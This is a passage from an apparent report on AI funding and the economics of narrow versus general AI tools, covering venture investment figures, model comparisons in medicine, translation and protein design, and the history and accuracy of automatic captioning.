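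Crunchbase counted $159 billion in venture funding in the third quarter, about 25% less than in the second, and $102 billion of it (64%) went to AI companies, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they received about a third of the money, compared with 53% for the 16 such companies in the second quarter. The largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the AI lab Safe Superintelligence and the data company Databricks. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round that spring, so one or two deals can substantially change the worldwide total from one quarter to the next.

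Other trackers give similar totals. The accounting firm KPMG put third-quarter venture funding at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698.3 billion for the first three quarters, twice the total a year earlier, while Crunchbase's figures add up to $669 billion. AI companies received 82.7% of US venture funding over those nine months, according to NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association.

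AI companies received more than half of the world's venture funding in 2025 but accounted for just under a third of the deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that half of the money invested in the United States that year went into 0.05% of the deals, or about eight deals. A few investors' decisions about a few companies can therefore produce most of the funding gap between general and narrow AI.

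The number of venture deals worldwide fell by 23%, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). This could be bad news for makers of narrow AI tools, who usually raise small rounds, but the count covers startups of every kind. The number was rising in the United States, where PitchBook-NVCA estimated 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, compared with 16,348 in all of 2025.

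### What businesses pay for

Frontier labs also receive most of what businesses spend on AI. The report *2026* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, put business spending on AI at $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Frontier labs received 69% of it, up from 50% the year before.

The same Menlo report shows Anthropic's share of what businesses pay for direct access to models rising from 40% to 55%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits if other investors believe this, so the exact percentages need confirming from a source without a stake. The labs' sales have certainly grown quickly, though. Based on sales in early 2026, Stanford HAI put annual revenue at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

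Even on Menlo's figures, business spending on products from companies other than the labs rose from about $16.5 billion to about $55 billion. In coding software, where competition from the labs is strongest, spending on the labs' products grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while spending on other companies' products nearly tripled to $10 billion. Menlo also estimates that 55% of AI spending came from new budgets. Businesses took the other 45% from what they already spent on software or staff, so some makers of older narrow software may have lost customers.

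Applications, as opposed to the models and computing power they run on, accounted for $77.3 billion of the spending. Coding tools and chatbots made up 76% of that. Healthcare applications came to $3.7 billion, excluding any that the labs sell themselves. Menlo suggests that businesses spend most where an AI agent can act, learn a routine and check its own results. That would favour coding tools over captioning tools, however valuable captions are to their readers.

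### Did funding for narrow fields fall?

The amount invested in narrow tools mostly did not fall, even though their share of AI investment did. This is some evidence that general systems did not take money away from them.

In Quid's data, AI companies not classed as generative raised about $174 billion in 2025, more than the $151 billion that all AI companies raised in 2024. Investment in non-generative companies therefore grew by at least 15%, and probably by much more. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI investment grew by more than 200%, and if it grew only slightly more than that, non-generative investment grew by about 80%. However, the non-generative category includes data centres and robots as well as narrow tools.

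Stanford HAI's series for the 25 focus areas covers investment from 2018 to 2025. Infrastructure and models grew the most steeply. Stanford HAI says other areas "have expanded as well", but it names only data management and the internet of things, neither of which consists mainly of narrow tools for people to use. It gives dollar values only for 2025, so readers can only estimate earlier changes in medicine or education from the height of a line on a chart.

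The number of AI companies funded for the first time is more encouraging. Quid counted 3,499 in 2025, 71% more than the year before. The same series, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), had risen only from 1,876 in 2021 to 2,049 in 2024. Only 311 of the 3,499 companies came up in Quid's search for generative AI. Funding events under $50 million also increased, from 2,951 to 4,464. Some of the growth may be relabelling, because software companies now have good reason to mention AI where they once would have left it out. But investors plainly did not stop backing small AI companies to fund large ones.

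PitchBook-NVCA reports the share of American venture funding that went to deals under $100 million. Multiplying that share by total funding gives the dollar amount, so the two can be examined separately without relying on company descriptions. The same calculation gives the amount that went to companies not classified as AI, using the AI shares for 2024 and 2025 in NVCA's yearbook.

| US venture funding | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
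|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $215 billion | $319 billion | $413 billion |
| Deals under $100 million, share | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |
| Deals under $100 million, amount | $94 billion | $106 billion | $51 billion |
| Companies not classed as AI, share | 49.1% | 34.6% | 14% |
| Companies not classed as AI, amount | $106 billion | $110 billion | $57 billion |

If the pace of the first half continues, smaller deals will total about $103 billion in 2026, and companies outside AI will raise about $114 billion. Both amounts are close to their 2025 levels and above their 2024 levels, before adjusting for inflation. Their shares of total investment fell sharply because the total grew so much. Worldwide, startups other than OpenAI and Anthropic raised $293 billion in the first half of 2026. In 2025, all startups, including those two, raised an average of $220 billion per half-year.

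None of these rows isolates narrow AI tools. Funding for medical software could have fallen while funding for startups building general agents rose by the same amount, leaving the total for smaller deals steady. The table also cannot show what would have happened without the boom. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not existed, investors might have put $130 billion a year into smaller deals, or they might have put in less, since excitement about frontier models may have first drawn them to AI.

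### The decline in AI drug discovery

Investment did fall in one narrow field, venture funding for companies that use AI to find new drugs. According to PitchBook figures reported in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025), investors made more than 40 deals worth about $1.8 billion in 2021. In 2025, they had made fewer than 20 by early September, worth about half as much in total. Even allowing for the remaining months, funding was well below its peak.

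Scott Schoenhaus, a financial analyst whom Rogelberg interviewed, blamed high interest rates, research cuts at large drug companies and uncertainty about tariffs. Investors were also waiting for proof that the technology worked. In a mid-stage trial, the AI drug company Recursion found that one of its drugs was safe, but it found little evidence that the drug helped patients. Schoenhaus did not mention investors leaving for general AI.

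Frontier labs raised record sums at the same interest rates, so high rates cannot be the whole explanation. They should hurt drug companies more, though, since a drug takes about ten years to develop and investors discount distant profits more heavily when rates are high. Starting from 2021 also exaggerates the decline. Total American venture funding fell from $359 billion that year to $166 billion in 2023, before the largest AI rounds, so a fall in any one field over those years may be unrelated to competition from general AI. Some funds may still have switched from drug discovery to frontier labs, but establishing this would require the funds' own records.

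Estimates of the field's size also depend heavily on the source, and can be used to argue either that medicine is short of money or that it has plenty. Quid's figure for pharmaceutical AI in 2025 was $10.6 billion, more than ten times what PitchBook had counted by September. The missing months cannot account for a gap that large, so the two must be including different companies or different kinds of funding. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) reports a Crunchbase figure of $15.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025 alone, which covers healthcare and biotech companies whether or not they use AI.

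Small companies in general may have more trouble raising money in the future. American venture funds raised $67 billion from their backers in 2025, the lowest amount in nine years, according to NVCA. In 2026, most new commitments went to large, established venture firms, while smaller ones struggled. If makers of narrow tools depend on smaller funds, investment in them could still fall, though it has not yet. NVCA points to a shortage of company sales and stock market listings, which has left investors with less cash to put into new funds. This differs from crowding out, although money tied up in frontier labs that have yet to go public may contribute.

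### What the totals leave out

Investment data list money under the company that first receives it, so all the money a captioning app raises counts as investment in the app, even the part it pays a frontier lab in fees. The app's revenue similarly overstates what it has left to improve its product if it keeps only a small part of each customer's payment.

General systems also cost far more to build. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's spending alone exceeded the total that medical and healthcare AI companies raised that year. Such costs help explain why the infrastructure and models category received about a hundred times as much investment as education technology. Narrow tools have become cheaper to build on top of general models, and PitchBook-NVCA notes that AI coding tools speed up development.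 An estimated 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, putting the year on course for a record. The same amount of money may now pay for more narrow tools than it did a few years ago.

Quid's private investment series also leaves out what companies spend on their own products. Our World in Data lists in-house research, capital spending, public funding and companies listed on the stock market among the exclusions. The series therefore omits Google's $40 billion plan for data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas, as well as any money Google, Apple and Microsoft spend on the captioning features in their own software. As more labs go public, it will also omit the money they raise on the stock market. General AI's share could then appear to fall even if the labs were spending more than ever.

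Government and charitable money could shift the comparison in the other direction, because these funders often choose projects for their social value. Quid's private investment figures exclude, for example, a public grant to develop a cancer-screening tool. Chinese government funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, more than the $132 billion of private investment that Chinese AI companies received between 2013 and 2025. Nobody appears to have divided public and charitable AI funding between narrow tools and general systems.

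The largest rounds can also look bigger than they are. Of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026, investors had committed $15 billion earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Correcting for this would narrow the gap between frontier labs and everyone else only slightly.

### What the figures can settle

Investment data can test the claim about shares better than the other two claims about underfunding. Narrow tools receive a smaller share than general systems. Two frontier labs took 43% of global venture funding in one half-year, so no reasonable classification of the other companies would put low-risk narrow tools ahead for that period. The exact share going to narrow tools is much less certain, particularly for accessibility tools, which have no category of their own.

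The data suggest that funding for smaller companies did not fall sharply, at least in the United States through mid-2026, but they do not rule out that crowding out kept these companies from receiving more. They also do not cover engineers or computing power, which frontier labs could take from toolmakers without affecting funding.

Investment figures cannot show whether more investment in narrow tools would be worthwhile for society, since low investment may only mean that another dollar would achieve little. That would be true if a general system already did the same job well enough, which researchers can test directly.

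## Tests of narrow tools against general systems on the same task

If a general model translates hospital leaflets as well and as cheaply as dedicated software, patients lose nothing when investors ignore the dedicated software. Researchers have compared narrow and general systems many times since 2023, but the results go out of date quickly and depend heavily on which systems were chosen.

### Early tests in finance and medicine

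In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on both financial documents and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compared the model with three freely available general models from other groups on 17 sets of financial tasks. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), BloombergGPT did significantly better on finance than existing models. One of the three general models, BLOOM, had more than three times as many parameters, so specialised training seemed to matter more than size.

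OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. On ConvFinQA, a set of questions about figures in company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly, ordinary people 47%, and GPT-4 69–76%, although GPT-4 had no special training in finance (*A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods*, 2025). *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a competing open project, says that a model trained on financial data soon goes out of date and is costly to retrain. General models go out of date too, but their developers can spread the cost of retraining over customers in many fields.

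A general model also outperformed specialized ones in medicine. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, was among the leaders on standard medical question sets until Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). For each question, Medprompt shows the model similar solved examples, has it reason step by step several times with the answer options reordered, and combines its answers (*From Medprompt to o1*, 2024). GPT-4 got the best results on all nine question sets. On one drawn from medical licensing exams, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, and it needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2. The researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

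Exam scores can overstate what a model understands. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right answer to each exam question with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, fell from 85% to 49%. A specialist model's accuracy might have fallen just as far, so the result casts more doubt on the exam than on the ranking of general and specialist models.

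### Medical images

Florea and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 95% on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam but did much worse on mammograms. They showed it each image with a multiple-choice question, without any training examples, and compared its accuracy with published results for specialised systems. On one collection, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a finding was malignant 53% of the time, compared with 82% for a system called Mammo-CLIP. On another, using a balanced sample of benign and malignant cases, GPT-5 scored 55%, barely better than guessing. A specialised system had scored about 80% on the same collection.

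The specialised systems had their own training and test procedures, so these were not direct comparisons, and the researchers advise caution. Still, a gap of 25 to 30 points is hard to explain by procedure alone. The gap may be smaller today, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and had already scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the first of these questions.

Training a model on medical data does not guarantee an advantage, however. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that large general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the most balanced performance on brain scans. MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, did very badly at identifying the specific diagnosis. MedGemma covers medicine broadly, and a small model may need to concentrate on something as narrow as mammograms, as Mammo-CLIP does, before it can beat a much larger one.

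Patient outcomes matter more than accuracy on stored images. The best evidence on outcomes comes from a Swedish trial of a narrow tool, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

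Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported earlier results from the trial, which showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

The effect on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, is less certain. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a 12% difference, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The interval cancer rate matters because a screening programme can catch a larger share of cancers simply by finding more slow-growing ones that would never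 have harmed anyone. Reassuringly, the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind. The saving in radiologists' time is valuable in either case.

The trial by Gommers and colleagues shows that a narrow tool can bring a large benefit when doctors use it in ordinary care. It does not show that a general system would have done worse, because the comparison was with radiologists working without AI. The Swedish government, a cancer charity and the regional cancer centres paid for the research. A single toolmaker would have had less reason to fund it, because evidence that AI-supported screening works also helps its competitors.

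### Translation

Translation allows fairer comparisons, because developers can run specialised and general models on the same test. Each year, developers enter their systems in a competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026). The competition covers many languages and kinds of text, and uses human judges. Developers also publish their own scores on the test material, usually using a language model as the judge.

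*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes Lumen, a translation model with 14 billion parameters. An AI judge scored it 4.60 out of 5 on average, and its developers call its performance comparable to that of leading proprietary systems. Those systems are probably many times larger, so Lumen should be much cheaper to run.

Another AI judge, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), ranked Lumen near the top, along with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5. Several general models with 9 to 20 billion parameters, roughly Lumen's size, finished near the bottom. Lumen's specialised training therefore seems to have made up for its smaller size relative to GPT-5.5.

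The AI company Cohere allows a more direct test of specialisation because it built a general model and a translation model on the same foundation and at the same size. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that the translation model scored 83.6 out of 100 on the 2026 test and the general model 76.5. The commercial services DeepL and Google Translate scored 81.4 and 68.2. The gap between Cohere's two models was wider when they had to follow a customer's glossary of required terms, such as product names. The translation model scored 89.7 on this and the general model 68.7.

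Three things weaken this result a little. The developers accepted some of their training examples only if an AI judge scored them highly enough, and they used the same scoring method for the main comparison, so the model may have learned partly to score well with that kind of judge. On an older test with a different measure, the general sibling scored slightly higher, 81.0 to 80.6. The main comparison also left out models with more than a trillion parameters, which probably excludes the best frontier models.

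In widely spoken languages, customers can choose between a large general model and a cheaper specialized one of similar quality, and companies have built both without subsidies. That is hard to call a shortage of narrow tools. A shortage is more plausible in languages with little available text.

### Protein design

Until recently, designing a new protein required specialised biology software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) showed that the company's general models could do much of the work by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, described in Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to one of five human proteins, which is the way many drugs work. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids to form each shape, and two others,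 Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the designs most worth making.

A laboratory company made 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Eighteen of the successes involved the same target, and another target had only one. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The two rates come from separate experiments, so the difference does not establish that RFdiffusion is better.

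OpenAI also compared its models with specialised programs on computer benchmarks. The table also includes a figure for designing whole protein folds, which comes from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
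| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence (0 to 1) | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models won most of these contests but lost the last one badly. On the first task, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, and the leading model was a separate one that OpenAI uses for its own research. Faisal notes that the models may have memorised some answers, because the protein structures in the tests were already public. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a useful drug.

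The main experiment worked because general and specialised programs did different parts of the job. SolubleMPNN and Boltz-2 came out of university research and are free to use, so in this case OpenAI, a frontier lab, benefited from spillovers from narrow tools. If nobody had funded them, it would have had to do without or build its own. Specialised tools are also still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) presents a program that raised the best score on a standard test of predicting the effects of mutations from 0.518 to 0.556, where 1 would mean ranking them all correctly.

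### How general models make narrow tools cheaper

A toolmaker can start from a general model and fine-tune it on examples of one task. For a small model, this takes only a few hours on a handful of specialised chips. OpenAI went further with GPT-4b micro, a model for redesigning proteins. Its researchers continued training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences, so that it kept some of what GPT-4o had learned.

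Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. An insurer that uses a frontier model to sort customers' letters by type, for example, could save 50,000 letters with the model's answers, remove the personal details, and train a small model to give the same answers. The small model could not write poetry or answer tax questions, but the insurer would not need it to. A distilled model also learns the large model's mistakes unless someone filters them out.

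General models can also produce training data that would be expensive to collect from people. After an early stage of training, Cohere's model translated more than 90% of its practice documents without a major error, so it had little left to learn from them. Kocmi and colleagues searched for documents it got wrong. A second model marked the errors in each faulty translation and a third corrected them, and the two repeated this up to ten times. The translation model then trained on pairs of faulty and corrected versions, which raised its score on the previous year's test from 76.2% to 80.1%.

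The method worked less well in languages that the AI judge handled poorly. A later training stage, which relied on the judge's scores, made translation worse in a few languages with little available text, and the researchers had to add another stage to fix this. General models may therefore do least to lower the cost of narrow tools for speakers of minority languages.

Automated coding cuts the cost of building the software itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this general model excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology. A small team might now need only days to rebuild a tool that once took specialists months, though it would still have to check that the copy works.

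These savings all lower the fixed cost of a narrow tool, but not all are spillovers. Cohere and OpenAI built their specialised models from their own general ones, so each company kept the saving. An outside toolmaker gets such a saving for free only if the developer releases the model at no charge, as Cohere did with its translation model.

The gains from specialising may also shrink as general models improve. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. It scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, against 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4, according to a note on the website prg-sh. A customer with ordinary needs might reasonably decide that a two-point gain does not justify a separate product.

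### The argument for small models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA argue that companies use large general models for far too much. They focus on agents, which call on a language model many times during a task. Most of those calls are repetitive and simple, such as extracting a date from an email or putting a request into the format another program expects. A small model, by which they mean one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, could handle them.

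"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It also cites small models that match or beat larger ones. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at common-sense reasoning and writing code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o at calling other software. A small model trained to use one format may also be more reliable than a large one that knows many and occasionally picks the wrong one.

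Defenders of large models reply that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, which helps even with a narrow task. For example, extracting a date from an email that says "the Friday after the bank holiday" requires some knowledge of the world. Belcak and colleagues answer that developers can fine-tune the small model until it is reliable enough, and can break hard problems into easy steps. The translation results support them, since Lumen ranked near the top alongside GPT-5.5 after specialised training, while untuned models of similar size finished near the bottom. The brain scan results show that specialised training is not always enough.

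Cost is a more serious problem for their argument. A frontier lab's computers serve millions of customers and are rarely idle. A company running its own small model pays for a computer even when nobody is using it. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much per request when its computer is always busy. If the computer is busy only 5% of the time, each request costs 20 times as much, which cancels the saving. The company must also pay engineers to keep the model running. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that "the jury is still out". The problem is worst for tools with few users, unless the model runs on a phone or laptop that the user already owns.

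The NVIDIA researchers give three reasons why companies have not switched to small models, which are apparently much cheaper: the money already spent on data centres for large models, tests that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. An early lead can indeed outlast the original reason for it, because developers keep improving whatever most people already use. But companies that pay for AI have a strong reason to look for a 90% saving, so their reluctance may mean that the real saving is smaller once they count idle computers and engineers' salaries.

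The two kinds of model can also work together. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default, with large ones reserved for complicated reasoning, very long documents and decisions that affect safety. Such an agent needs both general and narrow models, so spending less on either could make it worse.

### Where narrow tools still win

Specialist models are often faster. The best general models usually improve their answers by reasoning at length first, which takes time and computing power. Cohere trained its translation model to answer without this step because many customers would not accept the delay. Ten seconds is too long to wait for a translation during a conversation, for example, though it would be fine for a contract.

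A small model can also run on the user's own equipment. A hospital can process patients' records without sending them to another company, and a field worker can translate a conversation without an internet connection. These advantages come from the model's size, so a small general model has them too. Specialisation matters because it can make a small model good enough for the job, as it did for Lumen.

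Certification may be the most durable advantage of narrow tools. A hospital or regulator wants evidence about the exact product that doctors will use, which takes time to gather. More than four and a half years passed between the first enrolment in the Swedish mammography trial and the publication of its results on interval cancers. In that time, frontier labs replaced their leading models several times. A lab could keep an old version available for a hospital, but it has little commercial reason to do so for one task among thousands. A company that sells only mammography software depends on certification, so it has a stronger reason to maintain the approved version.

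## The case of captioning

Captions came to American television in 1972, decades before computers could write usable ones. Since then the government, broadcasters, television buyers, phone companies and AI developers have all paid for part of the work, for different reasons.

### Television before the mandates

The US government paid for the first captioned programme, a repeat of Julia Child's cooking show *The French Chef* on a Boston public station. According to *A New Civil Right*, a history from Gallaudet University Press, the commercial networks refused to follow because everyone could see these captions, and they feared that hearing viewers would switch channels. Engineers at the public broadcaster PBS, again with federal money, solved this problem by hiding the text in one of the 525 lines that made up a television picture, so that only viewers with a decoder would see it.

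In a PBS trial, 95% of viewers said they were interested in buying a decoder, and Sears began selling one in 1980 for $249. Backers had projected sales of 100,000 a year, but viewers bought fewer than 200,000 in the first eight years. Deaf people were more likely than others to be out of work, and retailers earned so little on each decoder that they had no reason to advertise it. Viewers also did not want to buy a decoder while so few programmes had captions, and networks would not caption more until more homes had decoders. A federal subsidy that cut the price of 50,000 decoders to $199.99 did not solve this problem.

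By 1988 the Department of Education was paying about 40% of all captioning costs, while networks, advertisers and donors paid most of the rest. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, took the private share as evidence that the market was working. A federal commission on deaf education thought that government money kept captioning prices high and discouraged competition. By 1989 nearly all prime-time network programmes had captions, but only about 90 of 1,400 local stations captioned their local news. Even with federal help, voluntary captioning had covered the programmes with the largest audiences but few others, as the market-size effect predicts.

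### How two laws created a market

The commission recommended building decoders into televisions, and Congress required it in the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990. Every set with a screen of at least 13 inches made or imported from July 1993 had to be able to display captions. *A New Civil Right* gives the cost of the chip as about $5 a set, or $3 if manufacturers used ten to twenty million of them. Americans bought about 20 million televisions a year, so the annual cost would be $60 million to $100 million. Viewers had already spent some $40 million on separate decoders, at around $200 each, and fewer than 200,000 homes had one.

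The electronics industry's trade association called the plan a "regressive excise" tax, because everyone would pay for a feature that few people needed. Everyone would indeed pay, but only a few dollars each. But hearing people wanted captions too. Asian and Latino Americans had made nearly 40% of decoder purchases in the late 1980s, perhaps because captions helped them learn English. Once the law took effect, the same association advertised captions as a reading aid for children and a way to follow a big game among noisy relatives.

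With decoders in every new set, viewers no longer had to decide whether to buy one. *Public Law 101-431* (1990), the text of the Act, gives as one of its reasons that a larger audience would encourage broadcasters to caption more. Some supporters hoped that this would make a captioning requirement unnecessary. However, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 directed the FCC to require captions on most television, according to a US health institute's guide, *Captions For Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Viewers*.

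A legal requirement can get programs captioned even when the prospect of a bigger audience would not persuade broadcasters to buy captions. Captioning an hour of television cost $1,000 to $2,000 around 1990. Suppose that an hour of local news costs $1,500 to caption and that 300 deaf viewers would each value the captions at $6. The captions are worth $1,800 to them, more than the cost. But the captions might bring the station only $200 in extra advertising, so it would not buy them, and 300 strangers have no practical way to pool their money. A law requiring the station to buy captions gives a captioning company a customer, and the company can invest in cheaper methods because it knows that the demand will last.

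The same law would make the station spend $1,500 captioning a programme for 50 deaf viewers, who would gain only $300 between them. A station that earns nothing from good captions also has a reason to buy the cheapest ones the rules allow. The mandate settles who pays, but someone still has to check whether the captions are worth having.

### How a computer writes captions

A speech recognition program converts speech to text. Older programs used three separate models. One matched the audio to speech sounds such as "sh", another matched those sounds to written characters, and a third estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Newer programs use a single model trained on huge collections of recordings and transcripts (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*). This model still combines the sound with the likely wording, which helps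 with mumbled words but also means the program can write something plausible that nobody said.

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words that the program replaced with wrong ones, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a doctor says "The patient should not take two tablets before the scan", and the caption reads "The patient should take ten tablets before the new scan". The program has dropped "not", replaced "two" with "ten" and added "new", which makes three errors in ten words, or a rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if a program adds enough words.

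This measure gives the harmless "new" the same weight as the missing "not". It can even score a worse caption above a better one. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the question "how do you spell exercise". The caption "how to spell exercise" keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%, compared with 20% for "how do you feel exercise".

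### What general research contributed

In 2005 the best systems had error rates of 20–30%. The best now average about 4.4% on a standard set of English tests, according to Harrington and colleagues. The tests have changed since then, so the comparison is rough.

In 2019, Google launched Live Transcribe, a free Android app that captions nearby speech. It developed the app with Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students, but the speech recognition came from a cloud service that Google already sold to other companies. The app therefore cost Google relatively little extra, and deaf users did not have to pay for the underlying research.

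OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in 2022 and let anyone download it. The company trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, probably far more than a small captioning company could have gathered and processed. Whisper is a narrow tool, since it only transcribes and translates speech. But it uses the transformer, a neural network design that researchers first built to translate text and that now underlies most general-purpose systems.

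Whisper may also have benefited from the work of earlier captioners. When a recording contains no speech, it sometimes writes phrases typical of subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This suggests that its training transcripts included subtitles written by people, some presumably for deaf viewers. If so, past spending on human captioning helped to automate captioning.

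Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking that covered 86 speech recognition systems by March 2026, 74 of them open-source. Cohere's Transcribe led on short English recordings with an error rate of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for the large version of Whisper. About a third of the open models used the part of Whisper that processes sound. Six of the ten most accurate systems used a large language model to write the text, so they benefited directly from spending on general AI. Transcribe did not use one, so a general language model is helpful but not essential. All of the systems also needed recordings of speech, which text from the internet cannot replace.

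A company that wants to sell a captioning app no longer has to pay most of the fixed cost of speech recognition, because free models are available. One of them, from NVIDIA, can transcribe an hour of audio in about a second on a data-centre chip. The captioning company still has to pay for the app and for any improvements its particular users need.

### Speech that programs get wrong

The leading systems get about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud but 5–12% when they speak spontaneously. Harrington and colleagues tested conversational speech from 13 young men with regional accents from Bradford and Leicester. Each man spoke for about five minutes in a quiet room, wearing a microphone around his neck. A version of Whisper got around 10% of the content wrong, and most of its word substitutions changed the meaning. The standard error rate would probably be higher, because the researchers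 counted "some of us" in place of "summer's" as one error and the standard measure would count three. They had no comparison group with standard accents, but an earlier study by Harrington found worse results for speakers from West Yorkshire than for speakers of standard southern English.

These men had good microphones, and nobody talked over them. Accuracy falls with background noise, overlapping voices and distance from the microphone, all of which are common in meetings. Standard tests rarely include such recordings, according to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which tested 40 systems on accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech. A deaf employee who chooses an app by its published error rate may therefore find it much less accurate at work.

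The largest measured gaps concern dysarthria, unclear speech caused by poor muscle control, for example in Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) compared healthy and dysarthric people speaking the same commands. One system had an error rate of 6.55% for healthy speakers and 61.90% for dysarthric speakers, and a second had rates of 27.35% and 135.26%. Studies cited in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) often found error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe cases.

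Speech recognition programs trained on hearing people also handle many deaf people's speech badly. *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017) cites a 13% error rate for single digits spoken by deaf people who were hard to understand, compared with almost no errors for hearing speakers. That result predates Whisper, and current systems may do better.

Part of the difficulty for small languages is that few people test how well models transcribe them. Whisper supports 99 languages and a model from Meta supports 1,676, but Srivastav and colleagues' multilingual tests cover only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Whisper's training data included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours each, and the smallest languages surely had much less. Adding languages can also make a model worse at English. When NVIDIA extended two of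 its English-centred models to 25 languages, their English error rates rose from 6.05% to 6.32% and from 6.50% to 7.15%. This gives companies whose customers mostly speak English a reason not to add languages.

Some errors are complete inventions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, so the people with the most trouble speaking were also the most likely to be misquoted. In another experiment, Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Developers have trained other captioning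 models on Whisper's output, so those models can pick up its faults as well as its strengths.

### The Speech Accessibility Project

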